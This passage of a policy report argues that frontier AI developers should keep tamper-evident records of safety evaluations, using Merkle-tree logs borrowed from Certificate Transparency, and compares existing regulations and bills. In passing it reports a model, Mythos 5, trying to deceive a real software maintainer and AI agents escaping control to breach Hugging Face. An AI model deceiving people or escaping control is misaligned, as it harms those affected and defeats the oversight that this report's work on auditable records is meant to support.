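4. combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the reviewer has it. The reviewer learns nothing about the content of the other seven entries, which matters if they are transcripts of weapons tests.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

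Laurie and colleagues specify that the software puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing the pair. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

### Proving that a log has only grown

The keeper periodically publishes a signed tree head, which contains the number of entries, the time, the root and the keeper's digital signature. Anyone who saves a copy can later check the log against it and prove any mismatch.

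Suppose an outsider saved the tree head when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and the outsider wants to know whether the first six are unchanged. The keeper supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider hashes h1234 with h56, which should give the old root. The outsider then hashes h56 with h78, and h1234 with the result, which should give the new root.

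If the keeper had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. A set that does produce both is called a consistency proof, and for a log of a million entries it needs at most 21 hashes.

The signatures also make misconduct easy to prove. If a keeper signs two tree heads that cannot belong to the same log, anyone can use the pair as evidence without access to the keeper's computers.

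### Different logs for different people

A dishonest log operator could maintain two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the public and the other to a victim. RFC 9162 acknowledges that its checks do not catch this, so users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The remedy is for outsiders to compare what they have seen. Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper is completely untrustworthy, that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and that auditors exchange the signed heads they receive. They also insist on frequent audits, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it unnoticed, even if the mathematics is sound.

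Newer systems give this job to witnesses. A witness receives a tree head, checks that this head extends the last one it signed for that log, and then adds its own signature. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*. Several are needed to show that everyone sees the same log.

Witnesses guard against conflicting versions of a log only if readers require enough signatures. Suppose a log has 15 witnesses and readers accept a tree head only if 10 have signed it. Two conflicting heads would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required only seven signatures, the keeper could show one version to seven witnesses and the other to seven different witnesses, and get both signed without any witness breaking the rules.

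Readers must also rely on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log project, explained that if the user and the person monitoring the log trust entirely separate groups of witnesses, the keeper can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing.

Transparency.dev reports that 15 purpose-built witness devices are in use. Trusted custodians look after them, but a single team is responsible for the network, so the project wants more independent organisations to join. Witnesses do not check the content of entries, so a witness to an AI developer's log would sign a tree even if it contained false test results.

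### How logs have failed

A log run by the security company Venafi failed in this way by accident. On 28 February 2017, after an outage at Amazon's storage service, Venafi's system restored an outdated backup and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries. About nine minutes later it signed another for 90,167. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) reported the same day that the log could not supply a consistency proof between the two. Ayer's independent monitor had also recorded a different certificate at one of the positions.

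The faulty head was online for about two minutes. Nine monitors received it, but two run by Google missed it because they had checked just before and just after.

Ben Laurie, who co-wrote RFC 9162, argued that a harmless and well-explained mistake should not disqualify a log. Venafi appeared to have kept every certificate, though in a different order. Ayer replied that an outsider could not distinguish Venafi's conduct from that of a malicious log. If browser makers forgave the mistake, they would have to tell every monitor to ignore one signed head, and software could no longer verify the log automatically. Thirteen days after the first failure, another backup fault caused the log to sign a head for an empty tree. Google's representative in the discussion said that caution had seemed right.

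Google has since applied the strict view widely. When an intruder might have obtained a DigiCert log's signing key, Google Chrome's *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explained that Chrome treats nearly all incidents alike because it "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior."

A single wrong bit can end a Certificate Transparency log. In June 2021 a monitor recalculated the root of a log called Yeti 2022 from its first 65,569,149 certificates, and the result did not match the root the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to one entry, whose hash had changed by one bit, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, and it would have needed a certificate that produced that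 hash. Websites were unaffected because each certificate carries receipts from more than one log.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Most of the causes were mistakes in software design or operation. Only one was a security compromise, and none of the known causes was an operator trying to hide a certificate. In six cases the log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added it. Ayer recommends that a log withhold the receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry.

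Outsiders sometimes notice a failure before the operator does. On 17 March 2025, Google told DigiCert that DigiCert's logs were missing the deadlines for adding certificates. DigiCert's engineers looked the next day and reported no major problem. Two weeks later, the company found that entries were missing from one log and recommended retiring it. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, attributes the delay to alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

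A log can also work correctly without anyone checking it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. All 12 were in public logs. Cloudflare runs a log and a monitoring service, but learned of the certificates only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its monitoring did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and it produced too many irrelevant alerts for staff to keep up. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

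That discovery was partly luck, because most of the software that would have relied on these certificates does not check for log receipts, and Fina could have issued them without logging them. Chrome now requires authorities to log every website certificate, according to DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. This requirement applies only to authorities that want Chrome to trust their certificates, and Chrome did not trust Fina by default.

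### A log for AI evaluations

An AI developer could use the same method without publishing its tests. For the earlier hacking evaluation, the procedure might be:

1. Before the run, the software saves a settings file with the details that a register of runs needs, including the exact model version and scoring code.
2. The software adds the file's hash to the log with a run number, and sends the signed tree head to an outsider, such as a regulator. The run starts only after the outsider has confirmed receipt.
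3. As each attempt ends, the software adds the hash of its transcript. A crashed attempt gets an entry too.
4. The software logs the hash of the score file. If engineers rescore the run later, they add a new entry and leave the old one in place.
5. Every day the developer sends the outsider the latest tree head, with a proof that it extends the previous day's. The outsider checks the proof and signs.
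6. The files stay with the developer, which shows them only to an authorised reviewer.

Each file should contain a long random number that the developer keeps secret until the review. Without it, an outsider could work out the content of a short file from its hash. If a file contained only the number of tasks solved out of 40, for example, anyone could hash all 41 possible scores and see which one matched.

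The separate tree head in step 2 is necessary because, with only a daily one, a developer could run the test in the morning, choose convenient settings at noon, and reorder that day's entries before sending the head in the evening. It could also alter transcripts until then. Sending a head every few minutes would nearly close this gap, and a head is only a few hundred bytes long.

A reviewer who later doubts the published "3 of 40" could make these checks:

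| Check | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The outsider received the hash of the settings file before the first attempt | The developer chose the settings after seeing results |
| All 400 transcripts match their logged hashes | Someone edited or replaced a transcript |
| Each tree head extends the one before | Someone removed or reordered entries |
| Every registered run has results or a recorded reason for stopping | The developer left out an unwelcome run |
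| The logged scoring code, applied to the transcripts, gives 3 of 40 | The published score is wrong |
| The logged model version matches the one on sale | The developer tested a different model |

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the drawing of random samples to the developer. The reviewer could also do this by picking entry numbers from the log, and the developer would then have to produce the files whose hashes appear in those entries.

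The log that Crosby and Wallach describe would also let a developer prove that a search returned every matching entry. The developer could then show a reviewer all the runs on one model without opening the rest of the log. The developer could also delete transcripts after the retention period, under agreed rules, and prove that nothing else was deleted.

Tamper-evident logging takes little computing power. A 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. At that rate, one core could log the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 in a little over three days, although long transcripts would take extra time to hash. The organisational work is harder, because the evaluation software has to send everything to the log, and DigiCert's experience suggests that someone must be clearly responsible for responding when it stops.

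A developer's log will probably break at some point too. Chrome can retire a broken log because other logs hold the same certificates, but a regulator could not discard the only log of a year's safety tests. The regulator would be under pressure to accept the developer's explanation, as Laurie wanted to accept Venafi's. The developer could avoid this by sending each hash to two logs run by different operators.

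### Tools in use and proposals

Developers already sign finished models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software lists all the model's files with their hashes, and the publisher signs the list. A group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025).

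A user can confirm from the signature that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has changed it since. The signature provides no evidence about how NVIDIA trained or tested the model. But the signed list would be useful in an evaluation log, because it identifies the tested version exactly. If the developer logs the list before the test, a reviewer can compare it with the model that later goes on sale.

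Standards for recording claims about products are also further along. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), a 2026 standards-track document, describes services that log signed statements about products. One such statement could be "We registered run 17 with these settings." Marques's *ML-DSA receipts in COSE for SCITT transparency services* announces a commercial tool that exports signed records of AI agents' actions in a format these services accept.

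A continuous chain of evidence from training data to a model's answers is still a proposal. A draft that Sharif submitted to the IETF would have the developer sign a statement at each stage, referring to the previous one. Sharif writes that no production system yet signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data.

| Tool | Status | What it could contribute to a review |
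|---|---|---|
| Signed models | In use | The exact version tested |
| Public certificate logs | In use at large scale | A proven design for the log itself |
| Witness devices | In use, 15 devices | Detection of conflicting versions of a log |
| Supply-chain statement logs | Published standard | A common format for registering runs |
| Signed records of agent actions | On offer from a vendor | Evidence of which actions an agent logged |
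| Signed chain from training data to output | One person's draft | A link from a result back to training |

Trusted hardware could strengthen several of these measures. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they are running, using a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. The witness devices use a custom board that checks its software at every stage of startup. For AI tests, such a signature could confirm that a transcript came from the registered program. But Crosby and Wallach warn that this approach depends on protecting the hardware from an attacker with complete physical access, and a developer has that access to its own computers.

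### What a log cannot show

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal that an entry was already false when it was recorded. The faulty airline records that Liu examined would have passed every later check if a developer had hashed them as soon as the software wrote them. Validation before the test would catch many such errors, and an outside evaluator could catch others by repeating part of the test. Deliberate fabrication is harder to detect, but a developer that logs each transcript within minutes has little time to fabricate a convincing one.

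A log cannot reveal a run that was never entered in it. Certificate Transparency largely solved this problem because most visitors' browsers reject certificates without a receipt from a log, which gives certificate authorities a reason to log what they issue. A regulator could similarly refuse to consider safety results from unregistered runs, which would stop a developer from submitting the lowest score from several of them.

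A developer could still try out versions of the test in private and register only the one that gave the result it wanted. An outsider can make this much less useful by choosing part of the test after registration, for example by drawing the 40 tasks from a pool of 200.

A rule that rejects unregistered results does not help when a developer runs an unregistered test, gets alarming results and keeps quiet about them. The developer does not want anyone to accept those results, so rejecting them does it no harm. Only a duty to register every run, backed by checks such as comparing the log with computing bills, would cover this case.

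Finally, nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. If J.P. Morgan Securities had logged hashes of its messages, the log would have shown exactly how many of the 47 million were gone, but not their contents. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records and recommend keeping copies elsewhere. Write-once (WORM) storage protects against accidents and most insiders. An encrypted copy held by an outsider also protects against the developer, as long as the developer does not hold the only key.

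An outsider can check that the files still exist by requesting a small random sample every month. If a tenth of the files had disappeared, a sample of 20 would include at least one missing file about 88% of the time.

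## The records a frontier AI rule would need to require

Six regimes give very different answers to the six questions about a record.

| Regime | What must be recorded | When | For how long | How anyone would detect a change | Who may see the original | If it is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation with test logs; event logs | Before sale; automatically in use | 10 years; logs at least 6 months | No rule | National authorities | Fines, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for deployers |
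| EU rules for the most capable models, with the Code | Model Report, descriptions of tests, a few sample outputs | By market entry | 10 years; incidents 5; full transcripts not stated | No method specified | European Commission | Same maximum, but only for a breach of the Act |
| California, New York and Illinois | Redacted parts of published documents; in Illinois, the audit report | On publication | 5 years; audit report while the model is deployed plus 5 | No rule | Auditors, in Illinois | No fine listed for loss; up to $1 million for a first false statement |
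| US broker-dealers | Every order, executed or not; business messages | During the trade | 3 to 6 years for most | WORM storage or an audit trail | SEC staff | Penalty for loss alone |
| US auditors | Procedures, evidence, reasoning and disagreements | File closed 14 days after the report | 7 years | No deletions after closing; late additions dated | PCAOB inspectors | Fines and bars; prison for wilful failure to keep papers |
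| US drug makers | Complete data from every batch test | As the work is done | At least 1 year past the batch's expiry | Audit trail | FDA inspectors | The drug counts as adulterated |

The rules for brokers, auditors and drug makers have four things in common. Staff create records as a routine part of the job, before anyone knows which ones will matter. The firm keeps originals as well as summaries. Anyone who changes a record later should leave a visible trace. And a regulator can punish the loss of a record without proving that the loss hurt anybody. The AI rules include only parts of this. The EU AI Act's event logs are routine, for instance, but its logging articles do not stop a company from rewriting them.

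The older rules differ most in how much they prescribe. The SEC lists what an order ticket must show, while the audit standard relies more on the competent-stranger test and leaves much of the file's content to the auditor's judgement. A list suits files that software can save automatically, because a company can know for certain whether it has complied. But nobody can list in advance what a good argument for releasing a model will contain. A frontier AI rule therefore needs a list for the test files and something like the competent-stranger test for the decisions.

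A frontier AI rule also needs to require testing. Brokers have orders to record because customers place them, and drug makers have test results to record because they must test every batch. Gluck (2026) observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. In those states, a strict duty to record every test might lead a nervous developer to run fewer tests. The EU has less of this problem because Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

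### A minimum list

The developer whose model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks would have to keep eight kinds of record before a reviewer could check its claims. The last two columns of the table give the nearest existing duty for each.

| Record | Claim nobody can check without it | EU (Code signatories) | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of all safety evaluation runs | "We did not pick the most reassuring result" | All relevant results, but no list of runs | None |
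| Full transcripts | "The model failed because it lacked the skill" | At least five random samples per evaluation, plus any that matter to the risk | None |
| Exact model version | "We sell the model we tested" | Description | None |
| Prompts, tools, limits and scoring code | "The test was demanding and the score is right" | Description | None |
| Safeguards in force during the test | "The model could not do it, rather than would not" | Description | None |
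| Thresholds, with every change | "We set the limit before we saw the score" | Key decisions tracked | Published framework, with material changes |
| Dated release decision and the evidence before it | "We knew of no serious problem at release" | Key decisions tracked; may be compiled on request | None |
| Incident logs, with a duty to stop deletion | "It happened once, and this is how" | Incident documentation for 5 years | Short report |

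No rule in force clearly requires any of these eight records in full for a frontier model. But EU lawmakers have already accepted the reason for keeping them. In Recital 71 of the AI Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), they describe information about how a high-risk system was developed and how it performs as essential for tracing what it did and verifying compliance. That reasoning applies at least as well to a model that may be able to break into computer networks.

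The register needs a definition of a safety evaluation, or the developer will decide case by case which runs count. One workable definition is any run that uses hazard tasks, whatever its purpose. This would include many debugging runs, but each register entry is only a few lines long.

A hash of the model's parameters is enough to show whether the version tested is the one on sale. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes this comparison in its list of evidence for auditors. But repeating a disputed test requires the model itself, as AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident did, so the developer should keep the tested version for as long as the other records. Storing a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes about 2 terabytes.

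The record of the release decision should list the hashes of the files that the decision-makers had when they approved it. If the company approved the release on 2 May and a test run with alarming results finished on 3 May, a reviewer could see that the managers had not ignored it. If the run finished on 1 May and isn't on the list, the reviewer would want to know why.

### Incidents and the duty to stop deletion

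The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how little current US law requires after an incident. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

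The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The escaped agents might well have met that definition. The amended text, as the Senate printed it, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

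Even a reportable incident yields few records. Companies have 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but all three states set a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent danger to life. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of these reporting rules requires the company to preserve the logs that statement is based on.

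A duty to stop deletion should begin when staff notice or software flags a possible incident, before lawyers decide whether it meets a legal definition. The duty should also cover more than the transcript of the incident. J.P. Morgan Securities lost messages because its legal holds protected only what somebody had already identified as relevant. A developer could suspend deletion for every run that used the same model or test environment, and resume it once an outside reviewer agreed.

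### Author, retention and integrity

Each entry needs to name the person or model version that made it, and anyone who approved it. Security standards have started to require this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that when an AI proactively takes a security-critical action, audit logs record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. It also sets out a format in which each saved change to a program lists the logs of the AI sessions behind it, with each log's location and hash.

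California's vetoed SB 1047 has the best retention period, as long as the model is available plus five years. A model the company never releases needs a fixed period instead. Seven years from the last run would match how long US auditors must keep the papers of an abandoned audit.

For integrity, the developer would send hashes to an outsider during each test, using the logging method developed for website certificates.

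### What rival proposals would have developers do

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for more scrutiny of developers' safety claims but differ on where it should come from. Some focus on improving publications. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report evaluations, based on a review of the literature on their shortcomings, and McCaslin and colleagues propose one for chemical and biological tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would rely on a leading machine-learning conference to enforce standards. A conference can reject papers that ignore its standards, but developers publish most safety claims in their own system cards, which don't need a conference's approval.

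Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publication is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power. Seeing how computing power was allocated would help auditors find tests missing from a register of runs.

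Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. They put the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A register and hashes made at the time of each test would reduce auditors' reliance on the company's word, but would not rule out deception on their own.

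*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) instead recommends that developers continuously host outside evaluators on site to examine at least the models' alignment and the monitoring and permissions of internal AI agents. An on-site evaluator can ask for a log before anyone deletes it, and may notice something that no rule required the company to record. However, outside auditors with less access can be more independent, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Embedded evaluators also need records, because they have no other way to check what happened before they arrived.

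How much access an auditor needs depends partly on what it is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model's inner workings they could see. When the task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. Seeing inside was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real response or substituted its response to a different input.

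A hash cannot reveal the false record which that substitution creates, so good archives do not remove the need for access to the model. The models audited in these two tasks were small classifiers, so the results may not apply to frontier models. The study also left documentation and logs for later work, so it does not measure how far a better archive could make up for less access.

ARI, an advocacy group, wants minimum federal standards for what every covered developer's safety framework contains (ARI, 2026). A duty to keep the eight records could be one of those standards.

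### The federal bill

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to turning these ideas into US law. Representatives introduced it on 23 July and sent it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep each unredacted report, with "materials supporting the report", for at least five years.

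Two separate archives are an improvement on the Illinois law, which lets a developer stop its auditor from taking copies. The bill also defines an incident more broadly, to include any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt.

The bill's record-keeping duty has three gaps. The bill doesn't require developers to create test records, so there may be little supporting material to keep. A developer could also argue that the duty doesn't cover a transcript that undermines its report, because the transcript doesn't support the report. US audit rules had the same weakness until the SEC extended them in 2003 to papers that contradict the auditor's conclusion. Finally, the bill's list of violations that carry a fine doesn't include failing to keep these materials or failing to show them to federal officials. A court could order the developer to comply, but that would not restore deleted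 files.

Oddly, the bill is stricter about redacted information than about the records behind safety assessments. A developer would have to send the government an unredacted copy of any document it published with redactions, and keep the redacted information for five years. The fine for failing to do either could reach $1 million a day. A developer could therefore be fined heavily for losing the name of a redacted software target but might not be fined for losing every transcript behind a safety assessment.

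### The cost of storage

Transcripts are mostly text, which is cheap to keep. Suppose a developer makes 5,000 evaluation runs, each producing 200,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). At four bytes per token, the archive would take up

5,000 × 200,000 × 4 bytes = 4 billion bytes,

or about 4 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a cheap memory stick. Tests of agents produce more, because one run can contain hundreds of long attempts. The table assumes a storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

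| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 runs of 200,000 tokens | 4 GB | $0.08 |
| 5,000 runs, each with 400 attempts of 200,000 tokens | 1.6 TB | $32 |
| 481 million transcripts of 200,000 tokens, as many as Anthropic searched in 2026 | 385 TB | $7,700 |
| 2 million attempts, each with a 1 GB copy of the practice computer | 2,000 TB | $40,000 |

Backups might triple these figures, but they would still be small for a company that trains frontier models. The archive becomes expensive in the last row, where the developer saves a new copy of each practice computer for every attempt. A developer can avoid most of that cost by saving one copy of each computer, along with the instructions for resetting it. The larger expense is likely to be the engineers who connect every test to the archive and keep it working.

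### Training and deployment logs

The case for keeping everything is weaker outside evaluations. Training logs can help explain why a model behaves as it does, and AISI could not establish this for Mythos 5 without them. The internal audit proposal lists several useful logs, including those that show where the training data came from, what the filters removed, and how the training code and settings changed. A rule could require developers to keep these logs without requiring them to keep every intermediate state of the model. The logs are also among a company's most valuable secrets, so reviewers should have to give a specific reason to see them.

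Deployment logs record what customers do with the model. A service that handles a billion conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would produce 8 TB a day, or about 2,900 TB a year. At the same price, storing a year of logs would cost about $58,000 a month. A large developer could afford this, but keeping the logs would create a permanent archive of people's medical worries and marital problems. A short retention period is better, with a longer one for conversations connected to an incident.

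A rule could reasonably treat the logs of AI agents working inside the developer the same way as evaluation transcripts. These logs contain little confidential information about outsiders, and METR lacked such logs when it tried to judge Anthropic's monitoring.

### Objections to mandatory records

Developers resist outside access partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can let someone copy a model or extract its training data. But a developer can keep records without revealing them, so the conflict starts only when an outsider asks to see them, and lawmakers can limit what is exposed. The Illinois General Assembly, for example, exempted auditors' working papers held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI summarise it.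 The second idea is risky because the auditors would again be relying on a summary they could not check.

Theft is a more serious concern. An archive of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals, and at 4 GB it would be much easier to smuggle out than 2 TB of model parameters. But a thief who had the model could often produce similar transcripts, so a developer that can protect its models should be able to protect its archive. The developer could encrypt the transcripts of successful attempts separately and require two people to open them. A government institute might store the records of weapons tests more safely than the company.

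Privacy is mainly a reason to keep deployment logs only briefly. Evaluation transcripts contain personal data less often, but some do, for example when Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer. Giving most readers redacted copies, as AISI and Anthropic did, would also work for tests built from real customers' conversations.

Mandatory records may also make people write less candidly. Software saves most of the eight records, so this mostly affects the ones people write, about thresholds and release decisions. The internal audit proposal would have auditors look for releases that went ahead despite documented dissent, which gives managers a reason to discourage staff from putting objections in writing. A developer could reduce this pressure by requiring each named reviewer to record agreement or objection before a release, so that objectors would not have to volunteer a memo. Legal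 protection also matters, and Gluck points out that California's law protects whistleblowers while New York's does not.

A rule can specify what a file must let a reviewer do, as the SEC does when it asks brokers for a "reasonably usable electronic format". This would mostly avoid locking in today's file formats or waiting for technical details to be settled, which can take a long time, as the EU's unfinished logging standards show. A reviewer of AI tests would need to be able to search the transcripts and score them again. Standard formats make more sense for published summaries, where McCaslin and colleagues expect them to save time for developers working to tight commercial deadlines.

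The burden on smaller firms depends on the thresholds lawmakers set. California, New York and Illinois apply most of their duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The federal bill has a lower tier for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and an upper tier for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A company must meet both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but earned only $40 million would fall outside both tiers. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

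Outside audits are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for the largest developers. But storing test files is cheap enough for any company that can pay to train a frontier model, so the duty to keep the eight records could apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.
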